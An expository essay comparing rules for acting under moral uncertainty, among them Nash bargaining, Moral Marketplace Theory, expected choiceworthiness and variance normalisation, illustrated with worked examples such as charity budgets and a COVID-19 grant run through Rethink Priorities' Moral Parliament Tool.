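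Kaczmarek and colleagues think choices can be grouped in a principled way. Because a rule for moral uncertainty is supposed to guide decisions, its options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should bargain over them jointly. This handles the case as described, but if Jenny learned about the $1 million only after deciding whether to kill, the principle would leave her with two separate bargains. It could also give different advice to two people with the same credences and the same future choices, if one could keep a longer plan in mind than the other.

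### James's charity budget

James has $10,000 to divide between poverty relief and animal welfare. He knows what each gift would achieve, and each dollar does as much good as the last, but he is unsure how much animal suffering matters. He has 70% credence in a theory on which it counts for little, which favours poverty relief, and 30% in a theory on which it counts for a great deal, which favours animal welfare. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, the Nash solution is to give $7,000 to poverty relief and $3,000 to animal welfare. If James instead maximised expected choiceworthiness, he would give the whole sum to one charity, unless the two tied exactly, in which case any division would do.

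Many people in James's position want to split the money, which seems to favour the Nash rule, but the rule rates a lottery just as highly. In this lottery, James would have a 70% chance of giving all $10,000 to poverty relief and a 30% chance of giving it all to animal welfare. The formula uses only expected scores, and on each theory the lottery has the same expected score as the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

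The cause is easier to see if we take the logarithm of the formula, which turns the product into the sum p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂). A logarithm grows more slowly as its input increases, so a loss on one theory counts for more than an equal gain on another. The rule is therefore cautious about which theory is true, but not about the facts, because it averages over the facts before taking the logarithm. A gamble that is either wonderful or terrible on every theory can score as high as an option that is safe on every theory.

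Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that adding up choiceworthiness handles James's case better. If extra dollars do less and less good, it can also recommend a split. If they don't, the desire to split may simply be a mistake. Greaves adds in her slides that people feel the same desire when they are uncertain about facts, such as which of two charities is more effective, and the Nash rule doesn't recommend splitting there either. A defender of the Nash rule could say that if many donors flipped weighted coins, their combined donations would be split in the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this solves a coordination problem among donors, whereas the question was what one person in doubt should do.

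Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, uses the coin flip as an objection to Nash's rule in general. When an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both rank a coin flip above giving it to either person. But someone who maximises expected utility values a coin flip at the average of its two results, so they can't rank it above both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had noticed this but didn't treat it as an objection, because any rule that really differs from adding up choiceworthiness must break some axiom of expected utility.

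Peitler argues that coin flips appeal for reasons that a theory of bargaining should set aside. People like to see that an arbitrator is treating them evenly, a coin is a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. These reasons are even weaker in James's case, since moral theories can't feel slighted. Peitler's alternative gives each party's disagreement point a score of 0 and its best option a score of 1, and then adds the scores. If we weight the scores by credence, this rule selects option B in the earlier three-option example for credences from 0.3 to 0.7, the same range as Nash's rule. At a credence of 0.8 it selects A outright, whereas Nash's rule selects a lottery.

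### How a theory with 1% credence can win

Under the Nash rule, as in the parliament, enormous stakes alone don't give a theory more influence. But a theory with tiny credence can still win if the disagreement point is terrible according to rival theories.

Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory on which humans matter most and 1% in a theory on which insects count for nearly everything because there are so many of them. They must choose between two flood barriers, and a town will flood if there is no deal between the two theories. The first barrier is slightly better for people, and the second spares a marsh full of insects. On the human-centred theory, the first barrier is 1 point better than the second, and the second is 1,000 points better than the flood. On the insect-centred theory, the second barrier is 1 point better than the first, and the first is 1 point better than the flood.

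The rule selects the barrier that spares the insects. Switching to the other barrier would increase the human-centred theory's gain by only a thousandth but halve the insect-centred theory's gain. Even after weighting by credence, the proportional loss is about five times the proportional gain. If the flood were only 98 points worse than the insect-sparing barrier on the human-centred theory, the rule would select the other barrier with certainty. If it were more than 198 points worse, the rule would select the insect-sparing barrier with certainty.

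Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition, for two options, under which a theory with 1% credence largely prevails over one with 99%. The disagreement point must be far worse than both options according to the 99% theory, and only slightly worse than the rival's favourite according to the 1% theory. A theory can also largely prevail if it scores the disagreement point above its rival's favourite, since that makes the rival's favourite ineligible. But if the disagreement point is the random-dictator baseline, or gives each theory the value of its worse option, the 1% theory's favourite gets only a 1% chance. They think it unclear whether real cases of apparent fanaticism meet the general condition.

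A theory that values all outcomes equally causes a different failure. Its gain is always 0, which makes the whole product 0, so every eligible option ties. Greaves points out that the rule therefore gives almost no guidance if we have any credence at all in such a theory. We could leave completely indifferent theories out of the formula, but a theory on which outcomes differ only minutely in value would keep its full weight, because scale doesn't affect the result. An arbitrarily small change in a theory could then take it from full influence to none.

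### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

In the 2019 preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the Nash approach is inferior to at least one version of adding up choiceworthiness, which first rescales the theories so that their scores are equally spread out. The problem of small worlds and James's coin flip count against the Nash approach. The most plausible reason to resist the conclusion is that the Nash approach is somewhat less prone to fanaticism, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake.

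Greaves and Cotton-Barratt repeated this verdict in the abstract of a 2023 working paper, but softened it in the version that the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published in 2024. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as saying in the published version that bargaining isn't obviously superior but "neither is it clearly inferior".

The softer verdict on small worlds seems right. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each of her two choices, equal credences produce a tie both times, so the rival rule doesn't tell her which option to pick. It does better only if she sets the scale once, over a wide range of options, and then she has to decide how wide that range should be. The objection from James's coin flip remains, because the formula treats a split and an equivalent lottery alike whatever the disagreement point.

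There is also a little evidence on how ordinary people judge such bargains. In their 2026 commentary *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe gave participants two scenarios. In one, over 80% thought the outcome Nash's theory gives was immoral, and in the other a plurality did. This is weak evidence about moral uncertainty, because people in a weak bargaining position can be exploited and moral theories can't.

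### Giving each theory a share of the resources

Another possible disagreement point gives each theory a share of what the person owns. Plant explored an internal bargain in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), in which agents representing each theory receive resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. Lloyd developed the idea in detail in a 2022 working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. In 2025, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defended a version they called Moral Marketplace Theory.

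Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens in her home town. On each theory, a dollar to its favoured charity is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other. If Jane gives d% of her money to deworming, and the two scales are comparable, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so Jane would maximise expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming. Under Moral Marketplace Theory, the deworming delegate owns 60% of the money and the soup-kitchen delegate owns 40%. Neither can gain from a deal, so Jane splits her money in those proportions.

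Kaczmarek and colleagues note that some large donors already seem to do something like this. Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divides its money among several "worldviews".

Shares also give James a reason to split his budget instead of flipping a coin, because each theory's delegate already controls part of the money and neither would gain by exchanging that part for a chance at the whole budget. When spending the shares separately would be wasteful, as in Jane's choice between the fertility and contraception charities, the delegates can still make a deal, and the Nash formula then selects bed nets.

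Lloyd argues that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's disagreement points penalise risk-averse theories. For example, a banker might have 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The health theory is risk-averse because its score is the square root of the fraction of the money that goes to health. The other theory's score is the fraction that goes to future generations. Under the random-dictator baseline, a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good for the health theory as its 60% chance of getting everything, so the Nash rule gives health only about half the money. If the disagreement point is instead the worst outcome for each theory, health gets about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost it money. With property shares, health gets 60% whether or not its theory is risk-averse.

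Delegates can also trade across decisions. In another of Lloyd's examples, a person has 100 units of money now and will have 100 more later. The delegates of two equally weighted theories each control half. One theory places most value on a project that only the present money can fund, and the other on a project that only the later money can fund. If the delegates spend their shares separately, each theory scores 750. If they agree to fund one project with all the present money and the other with all the later money, each theory scores 1,100. Contracts like this give each delegate control over the decisions that matter most to their theory, as the joint bargain did in Jenny's case. But shares also give bargaining power to the delegates of unpopular theories. The delegate of a theory with 5% credence could spend their share on something the other delegates consider harmful, and the others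 would have to offer them something to prevent it.

### Deals without the Nash formula

Because some moral theories don't treat risk in the way the Nash formula requires, Lloyd's theory chooses among possible deals with a different rule, tentatively one called Position Maximin. This rule considers only deals that leave no theory worse off than having no deal and that no other deal improves on for every theory. Each theory ranks these deals, and the rule selects the deal whose lowest ranking is as high as possible. Suppose one theory ranks three deals in the order X, Y, Z, another ranks them Z, Y, X, and a third ranks them Y, X, Z. The rule selects Y because it is the only deal that no theory ranks last.

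This works with theories that provide only a ranking, but it makes the result depend on how we count the deals. If Y comes in many slightly different versions, each version takes a place in the rankings, and this can change which deal wins. For divisible resources, Lloyd assumes there is one right way to measure each resource, such as in hours rather than hours squared.

Lloyd also has to decide what happens to a contract when the person learns something new. In one example, the delegates for theories T1 and T2 each have 50 units of money now, and there is a 20% chance that each will get 50 more later. T2's delegate would spend the later money on something terrible according to T1. T1's delegate therefore spends all 50 present units on what T2 recommends, and in return T2's delegate promises to spend about 25 of its later units on what T1 recommends.

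If the money arrives, Lloyd thinks the person should follow the contract the delegates would have made if they had known it was coming. T2 would then spend only about 5 units on what T1 wants, a fifth of what its delegate promised. The same rule would cancel the bets on the size of the universe. The delegates sign the original contract only because Lloyd has them believe it will be strictly enforced, so the approach relies on a false belief, much as Newberry and Ord's parliament relies on an imaginary lottery.

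### Choices that nobody can divide

Many moral choices don't involve a divisible resource. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the random-dictator baseline, and the delegates can make deals before the lottery.

In one of their cases, a flood has trapped 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You can save all the animals in one shaft and lose the rest, or do nothing, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. You have equal credence in Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and in Shelly Kagan's view that it counts for less, say a quarter as much. Singer's view favours saving the canaries, and Kagan's favours saving the giraffes. A coin toss between the shafts has an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Doing nothing scores 18 and 9, which is better on both views, so the delegates agree to do nothing.

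Sometimes the delegates have no deal to make. Suppose you could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing two others, and you have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push him. The lottery then gives a 10% chance that you push him. The three philosophers disagree about whether this is plausible. They also offer a version in which you do whatever is most likely to win the lottery. This rules out pushing the man, but a theory with 51% credence would then win every such choice unless the delegates could trade across choices.

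Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that Moral Marketplace Theory has a further advantage when one moral theory is much more demanding than another. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and could use it to save a child's life instead. He is confident in a common-sense theory that permits either, but has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate. If he adds up choiceworthiness, he should donate everything, even if that credence is small. Under Moral Marketplace Theory, the common-sense delegate is indifferent and may spend its share on the car, so George only has to donate the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view.

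If the common-sense theory really is indifferent, though, donating everything is a Pareto improvement, since it is better on Singer's view and no worse on the other. Nash's conditions rule out passing up such an improvement. The formula can't rank George's options, because the indifferent theory's gain, and so the product, is 0 whatever he does. But he is in the same position as the diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, for whom ordering the foie gras seemed a mistake. George would have a better defence if common-sense morality gave some positive weight to his own interest in the car, because its delegate would then have a reason to keep its share.

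## The rival approach of putting all moral views on one scale

The main alternative to bargaining is to put every theory's scores on one scale, multiply each score by a person's credence in that theory, and add up the results for each option. The person then chooses the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, and MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default for anyone in moral doubt.

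*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory that scores a gift to the charity Malaria Consortium at 1,000 and a gift to close relatives at 10. The other 60% is in a theory that puts family first and scores the same gifts at 40 and 60. The charity's total is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The winner should therefore give to the charity, even though the family-first theory is more likely to be true, because the two gifts differ by only 20 points on that theory and by 990 on the impartial one.

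### Treating moral doubt like any other doubt

People already weigh stakes by probability when they are unsure about facts. Drivers wear seatbelts because a crash, though unlikely, would be terrible. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to use a different rule when the doubt is about morality. They argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, because the same is true of mathematics. A person who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

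Their best argument for treating moral and factual doubt alike concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that counts as a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens do. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to go to great lengths to find out which kind she has before deciding. Philosophers who think moral doubt never bears on what to do must accept this odd result, but others seem to have little reason to.

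The rule also keeps a person's choices consistent, as long as the scale stays fixed. Each option has one total, so the rule can't produce the cyclical verdicts that a parliament can. It also handles the case that led Gustafsson to give up following the favourite theory. In that case, a new argument raises one theory's credence to 0.6, and the person then chooses between a partisan option and a compromise. If the two theories' units are equal, the partisan option has an expected gain of 0.6 × 1 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 relative to the compromise, so the person always compromises. Under other exchange rates, they might take the partisan option when the argument supports one of the theories, but they would then compromise when it supports the other. They therefore never follow the plan of taking the partisan option in both situations, which is worse according to both theories.

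### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a more general reason to add. His theorem is about combining the preferences of several people, but it applies equally to theories. It has three main conditions:

- Each theory ranks lotteries by their expected scores.
- The person's overall ranking does the same, using some set of overall scores.
- If every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the overall ranking does too.

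If the theories and the person also agree on the probabilities, an option's overall score must be a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, plus an arbitrary constant. Here uᵢ is the option's score on theory i, and wᵢ is that theory's weight, which cannot be negative.

With two theories, we can see why by plotting each option as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. A coin toss between two options lies halfway between their points. The third condition makes an option's overall score depend only on its position, and the second puts the coin toss's overall score halfway between those of the two options. The overall score must therefore change at a steady rate in any given direction, as height does on a flat slope, and only a weighted sum does this.

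The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiplied one theory's scores by ten and divided its weight by ten, the ranking would stay the same. Harsanyi added impartiality between people and arrived at a form of utilitarianism, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his result covers only choices that don't affect who exists. But impartiality requires a common unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) points out that Alice's preferences between coffee and tea and Bob's between beer and vodka don't tell us whose preference is stronger. For moral theories, each weight combines a credence with an exchange rate, and the theorem provides neither.

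Bargaining rules also use weights but don't keep them fixed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on work with the same three philosophers, observes that any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, and that the Nash solution in effect picks new weights for each set of options. In the earlier three-option example, the Nash solution at 80% credence in T1 was a lottery between A, which scores 1 on T1 and 0 on the other theory, and B, which scores 0.7 on both. A and B tie when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule implicitly uses these weights even though the credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Defenders of the Nash solution therefore have to reject Harsanyi's second condition, for example by holding that a coin toss can be better than either of its results.

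### Looking for an exchange rate

Some comparisons between theories seem easy. If two views differ only on whether animals have the same rights as humans, killing an animal is clearly worse on the view that they do. Comparisons can also start from a case on which the theories agree. MacAskill and colleagues use this method for people like George, who must choose between buying his dream car and saving a child. They put the cost of saving a life at about $3,200 and note that even common-sense morality requires someone to pay that much to save a child drowning nearby. It still seems to require this if the child would otherwise have only a one-in-ten chance of drowning, but the judgment becomes less certain at one in a hundred.

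They infer that if Peter Singer is right, giving matters 10 to 100 times as much as keeping the money does if he is wrong. George should therefore give if his credence in Singer's view is at least 10%, and may buy the car if it is below 1%. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough, but it shows that the rule doesn't automatically favor the most demanding theory.

This method fails for some theories that look very similar. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so we might use the value of saving one person as the common unit. Suppose a drug gives Annie nine more years of life, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, the drug is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit to the prioritarian. If she is 64, it is still worth 9 units to the utilitarian but only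 √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. Equating the two values makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units in the first case and nearly 17 in the second, and neither theory gives a reason to prefer either rate.

Makins would take the numbers from the person instead. The lottery winner asks how much they would want each option if a given theory were true. The answers all fall on the scale of one person's desires, so a theory that puts enormous stakes on a choice can't dominate unless the winner would care that much. This avoids the exchange rate, but it also lets people discount a demanding theory by not caring much about what it demands. It doesn't help two donors who disagree, since each would have a separate scale.

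### Giving each theory the same spread

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose *variance normalisation* for theories that have no natural exchange rate. This method divides each theory's scores for the options by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, so that every theory has the same spread. It then adds up the scores, weighted by credence in each theory.

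Ted Lockhart had earlier suggested making the gap between the best and worst options equal for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into two groups. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. If the ranges are equal across everything she might ever do, a lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second, so she would have to tell a murderer at the door where her family is. Equal variance reduces the problem, because a theory with most of its scores at the two extremes has a large standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the gap between those extremes.

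MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that theories have "equal say" when their variances are equal. The first is that a theory that scores every option the same has no influence. If we plot theories as points, a theory's distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from having no influence. The second is that, if we don't know how a person's credence is divided, equal variance is the only scaling on which a tiny increase in any theory's credence improves the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory's own rescaled scores. Andrew Sepielli, a critic of Lockhart's version, replies that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where a real comparison between theories exists, and recommend equal say only where none does.

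When there are only two options, giving theories equal say means that the side with more credence always wins, because rescaling makes the gap between the options exactly 2 on every theory that isn't indifferent. Under this rule, someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine should eat it, however terrible it would be if they were wrong. The rule also takes Gustafsson's partisan option every time, just as following the favourite theory does, and he counts variance normalisation among the methods his argument defeats. Rescaling within each decision loses the sensitivity to stakes and the consistency that made adding attractive.

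### Abdullah's four grants

Rescaling within a decision also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in two theories, T1 and T2, and can fund one of several grants. The last two columns show each grant's average rescaled score, first with three grants available and then with four.

| | T1 | T2 | Three grants | Four grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
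| First grant | 10 | 10 | 2.34 | **1.23** |
| Second grant | 20 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Third grant | 15 | 9 | **2.84** | 1.21 |
| Fourth grant | −50 | 0 | – | −0.88 |

With three grants, the standard deviations are about 4.1 on T1 and 4.5 on T2. The third grant scores 5 points higher than the first on T1 and 1 point lower on T2. Dividing by the standard deviations turns these differences into a gain of 1.22 and a loss of 0.22. Adding a fourth grant raises T1's standard deviation to 28.4 but barely changes T2's. The third grant's gain over the first then shrinks to 0.18, which is less than its loss of 0.21, so the first grant wins.

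One proposed repair measures spread only among undominated options, meaning those that no other option beats on one theory while doing at least as well on the rest. The fourth grant is dominated, since the first and third are better on both theories, so the repair ignores it and the third grant wins again. But if the fourth grant scored 10.1 on T2 instead of 0, it would no longer be dominated, because it would be the best grant on that theory. T1's standard deviation would again be 28.4, and the first grant would win by 1.36 to 1.33. Abdullah still wouldn't fund the fourth grant, whose average would be only 0.31. The repair therefore excludes dominated options, but an option that is terrible on one theory can still change the result if it is slightly better than the others on another.

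Splitting an option in two can also change the spread. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, so that two versions of a grant each count for half as much as the original. This solves the problem once the sizes are set, but MacAskill and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing them.

Abdullah could avoid all these shifts by setting the scale once, over every option anyone might face. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale within each decision, mainly because nobody could work out the spread over all conceivable options. Newberry and Ord note that deciding how wide a parliament's agenda should be raises much the same dilemma.

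### One person against five billion

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend equal variance for combining people's preferences as well as theories. Cederborg objects to this in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which imagines a powerful AI that adds up the rescaled preferences of billions of people. For one of them, Bob, the only acceptable option is for the AI to build one particular successor and hand over control to it. He considers all other options equally bad.

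Suppose there are N options, and Bob gives his favourite a score of 1 and everything else 0. The standard deviation of his scores is about 1/√N, so dividing his scores by it puts his favourite about √N above every other option. Someone who finds half the options good and half bad ends up with a gap of only 2 between the good and bad options. If N is 10²⁰, Bob's gap is 10 billion, so he outweighs about 5 billion such people even if they all consider his favourite bad. With ten times as many options, he would outweigh about 16 billion, roughly twice the world's population.

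Such a large number of options is plausible, because Cederborg counts every possible design for a successor AI, and slight variations on a design are separate options. Giving the options sizes wouldn't help much, because Bob's gap would fall to 2 only if his favourite made up half of the total, and there is no reason to give it that much. Lockhart's equal ranges would give Bob no more weight than anyone else, but they would bring back Sophie's problem with the murderer.

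Cederborg thinks the problem doesn't arise between moral theories, because a person in doubt considers far fewer actions. That's nearly right for a handful of options. With four, a theory that accepts only one has a gap of 2.3, compared with 2 for a theory that accepts half. With a hundred, the strict theory's gap is 10, which gives it five times the influence of the other at equal credence. People could also gain influence by pretending to be like Bob, a risk that doesn't arise with theories.

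### Whether tiny credences should ever decide

With a fixed scale, the rule can make a theory determine what a person should do even if they are almost sure it is false. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total happiness would double. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the person should support the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure that only the average matters.

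This problem is largely due to the exchange rate. If we treated one unit of average happiness as equal to a vast number of units of total happiness, the average view would dominate instead. But the problem remains even when the comparison is straightforward. Suppose someone has one-in-10,000 credence that killing an insect is as bad as killing a human, and otherwise thinks insects don't matter at all. Spraying a swamp would save one person from malaria and kill 20,000 mosquitoes. The expected loss is the equivalent of 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 human lives, so the rule forbids spraying.

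Defenders can say that this is what taking stakes seriously means. Makins considers swamping and sensitivity to stakes inseparable, because the same multiplication that justifies wearing a seatbelt also rules out the spraying. Defenders can add that if the verdict seems absurd, the person's credence may be lower than one in 10,000. MacAskill and colleagues reply similarly to the complaint that their rule is too demanding. They argue that a theory's implausible demands are already a reason for low credence in it, so holding them against the rule as well counts them twice. This reply is weaker when the stakes have no limit, because for any credence above zero, some number of mosquitoes is large enough to outweigh it.

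Nick Beckstead's argument makes fanaticism harder to reject. Someone who is certain to save ten lives could swap this for a 99% chance of saving a hundred, then for a slightly lower chance of saving a thousand, and so on, with each swap multiplying the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. Every swap looks like a clear improvement. But after 2,000 swaps, they have about a one-in-540-million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and will almost certainly save nobody.

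If you accept every swap and the final result, your choice depends on a tiny probability. If you refuse one of the swaps, you are timid, because you turn down a tenfold gain to avoid a 1% fall in its probability. The only other option is to accept each swap but prefer the original ten lives to the final gamble, which makes your preferences cyclical. Newberry and Ord, who accept cycles, suggest that a timid rule for moral uncertainty might also be worth exploring.

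The argument is about uncertain facts, and it transfers to moral uncertainty only if we can say that one theory puts ten times as much at stake as another. People who reject all such comparisons can't construct the chain of swaps between theories, so the argument gives them no reason to accept fanaticism under moral uncertainty, though they still have to deal with the parliament's cycles. People who accept the comparisons must choose between fanaticism, timidity and cycles. Timidity seems the least bad, because it's easier to believe that gains stop mattering at some point than that a one in 540 million chance should outweigh near certainty. But accepting it means giving up the simple sum in extreme cases.

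### Whether delegates would pay for moral information

Adding up choiceworthiness gives people a reason to investigate moral questions before they act. Suppose that each of Jane's two theories scores its own favoured charity at 10, bed nets at 6 and the other theory's favourite at −10, all on one scale. Without more information, she should fund bed nets, for a total of 6. If a course of study would settle which theory is true, she could fund the right charity and score 10. If each dollar does equal good, it is worth spending up to 40% of her savings on the study, since giving the remaining 60% to the right charity would do as much good as giving everything to bed nets.

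One objection to bargaining is that Jane's delegates would have no reason to pay for the study. Her credence today must equal the average of the credences she expects to have after studying, or she should already have changed it, so no delegation can expect to gain seats. If the study has an equal chance of giving either side all 100 seats, each side expects 50 on average, which is what it has now.

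Delegates care about outcomes rather than seats, but this makes the objection stronger. Without the study, they agree on bed nets, which score 6 for both sides. With the study, each side has an even chance of scoring 10 or −10, for an average of 0, so both sides would give something up to stop Jane from finding out the truth.

The problem comes from giving the delegates Jane's own credences. We could instead have each delegate predict the study's results assuming their own theory is true. The utilitarian delegates would then expect it to vindicate utilitarianism and raise their score from 6 to 10, and the anti-natalists would expect the same for their own view. Both sides would spend up to 40% of the money, as the rival rule recommends. The assumption is reasonable because a theory's score is supposed to measure how good an option is if that theory is true. Jane would have to imagine delegates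 who are certain of things she doubts, but Newberry and Ord already have her imagine delegates who believe in a lottery that never happens.

This repair doesn't work with every voting rule. If Jane were 95% sure of utilitarianism, adding up the scores would give the fertility charity 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so she should spend up to a tenth of her savings on the study. Under a plain majority vote, the utilitarian delegates would be certain of getting 10 and would refuse to spend anything. If they believed a lottery would decide, they would expect only 9 without the study and would also be willing to pay a tenth.

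## What different rules decide when given the same moral views

Most of the examples so far compare two or three theories using invented scores. In 2024 Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool, which applies eight decision rules to larger sets of moral views and shows how each would divide a charitable budget.

The tool represents each moral view, or "worldview", with numbers from 0 to 1. These are the weights the view gives to humans and other animals, to present and future people, to preventing bad things and creating good ones, and to pleasure, flourishing and justice. Further settings cover its attitude to risk. Each of 19 hypothetical projects has a scale, which is the value it would create if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully, and a breakdown of where its benefits go. A project's score on a worldview depends on its scale, its chance of success and how much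 of its effect counts under that worldview. The Kantian worldview, for instance, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, so a project that helps only shrimp scores zero on it, whatever the project's scale.

Three of the eight rules apply a formula to these scores: following the favourite theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness, and maximin, which selects the division of money that is best for the least satisfied worldview. Three others are voting methods. In approval voting, delegates approve any division that gives them at least 80% of what their ideal division would. The Borda count awards points according to how highly each delegate ranks a project, and ranked-choice voting eliminates the least popular project and transfers its votes until one project has a majority. The last two give each worldview a share of the budget. In the tool's Moral Marketplace, each worldview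 spends its share, while Nash bargaining also looks for deals between worldviews.

Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to build a moral parliament for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Forms of utilitarianism held two thirds of the seats. Following the favourite theory sent the money to projects against global catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided it between shrimp welfare and AI, and ranked-choice voting gave it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across causes, and the two bargaining rules spread it most widely.

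The survey was only a rough guide to the allocation of seats. Respondents reported which moral view they identified with most, not how they divided their credence among views. Rethink Priorities chose the detailed worldviews and all the project scores.

### Six worldviews and a COVID budget

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, includes all the inputs for a smaller run, so readers can follow the calculation. A local government has a grant to fight COVID-19 and can choose among five projects. Six worldviews have the same number of seats. The Social Engineer's goal is to transform healthcare for future societies, the Rule of Rescue puts people in immediate danger first, and the goal of Capabilities is for everyone to have the freedom and resources to flourish. The other three are a Utilitarian, a Libertarian and Redress, whose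 goal is to make up for past injustices in healthcare.

The run uses six moral dimensions, such as the age of the people who benefit and whether a project promotes autonomy or general wellbeing. The Utilitarian's score for vaccine research depends on only these two, because the Utilitarian gives full weight to everything in the other four. Children receive 30% of the project's benefits, adults 60% and the elderly 10%, and the Utilitarian weights these groups at 0.42, 1 and 0.13. That gives 0.126 + 0.6 + 0.013 = 0.739. The Utilitarian also values only the 90% of the benefits that count as general wellbeing, so the score is 0.739 × 0.9 = 0.665, or 66.5 out of 100. Multiplying out the other inputs in the same way gives these scores:

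| | Air filters in schools | Mask enforcement | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 15.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | **34.6** | 1.6 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.2 | 16.3 | **31.0** | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Capabilities | **35.9** | 14.1 | 10.8 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Utilitarian | 24.6 | 60.8 | 30.0 | **66.5** | 59.1 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | **20.6** |
| Redress | 6.1 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 4.9 | **9.7** |
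| Average | 14.7 | 17.1 | 14.2 | **22.3** | 20.1 |

The rules then divide the budget very differently, assuming that each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | No answer, because all six worldviews have equal seats |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Everything to vaccine research |
| Borda count | Everything to vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and outreach only |
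| Moral Marketplace | A third each to research and outreach, a sixth each to air filters and antivirals |
| Maximin | A fairly even spread |

Vaccine outreach wins the Borda count because no worldview ranks it below third. Vaccine research has the highest average even though the Rule of Rescue and Redress rank it last. Only half the delegates approve the division that wins under approval voting.

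The rules disagree partly because some worldviews produce much larger scores than others. The Utilitarian gives full weight to nearly everything, so its best project scores 66.5, while Redress is more selective and its best project scores 9.7. This doesn't show that a utilitarian has seven times as much at stake. If we rescale the scores so that every worldview's favourite project gets 100, outreach averages 63 and research 56, and maximising expected choiceworthiness agrees with the Borda count. The way the tool's designers filled in the weights therefore sets an exchange rate between moral views.

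One assumption about the facts affects the result about as much as the choice of rule does. In *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (2025), Clatterbuck ran the same parliament assuming diminishing returns, so that each extra dollar does less good. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then gave the two vaccine projects together only a slight majority of the money.

### When the choice of rule matters less

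The rules differ less when the delegates mostly agree. Rethink Priorities built another parliament to divide money among four global health charities, using the moral weights of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MiracleFeet, which treats club foot, scored 1,299; malaria prevention scored 1,106; Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families, scored 826; and contraception scored 454. Under the tool's default setting, four times the money does twice the good, so the best division is proportional to the squares of the scores, and Heifer International gets 18%.

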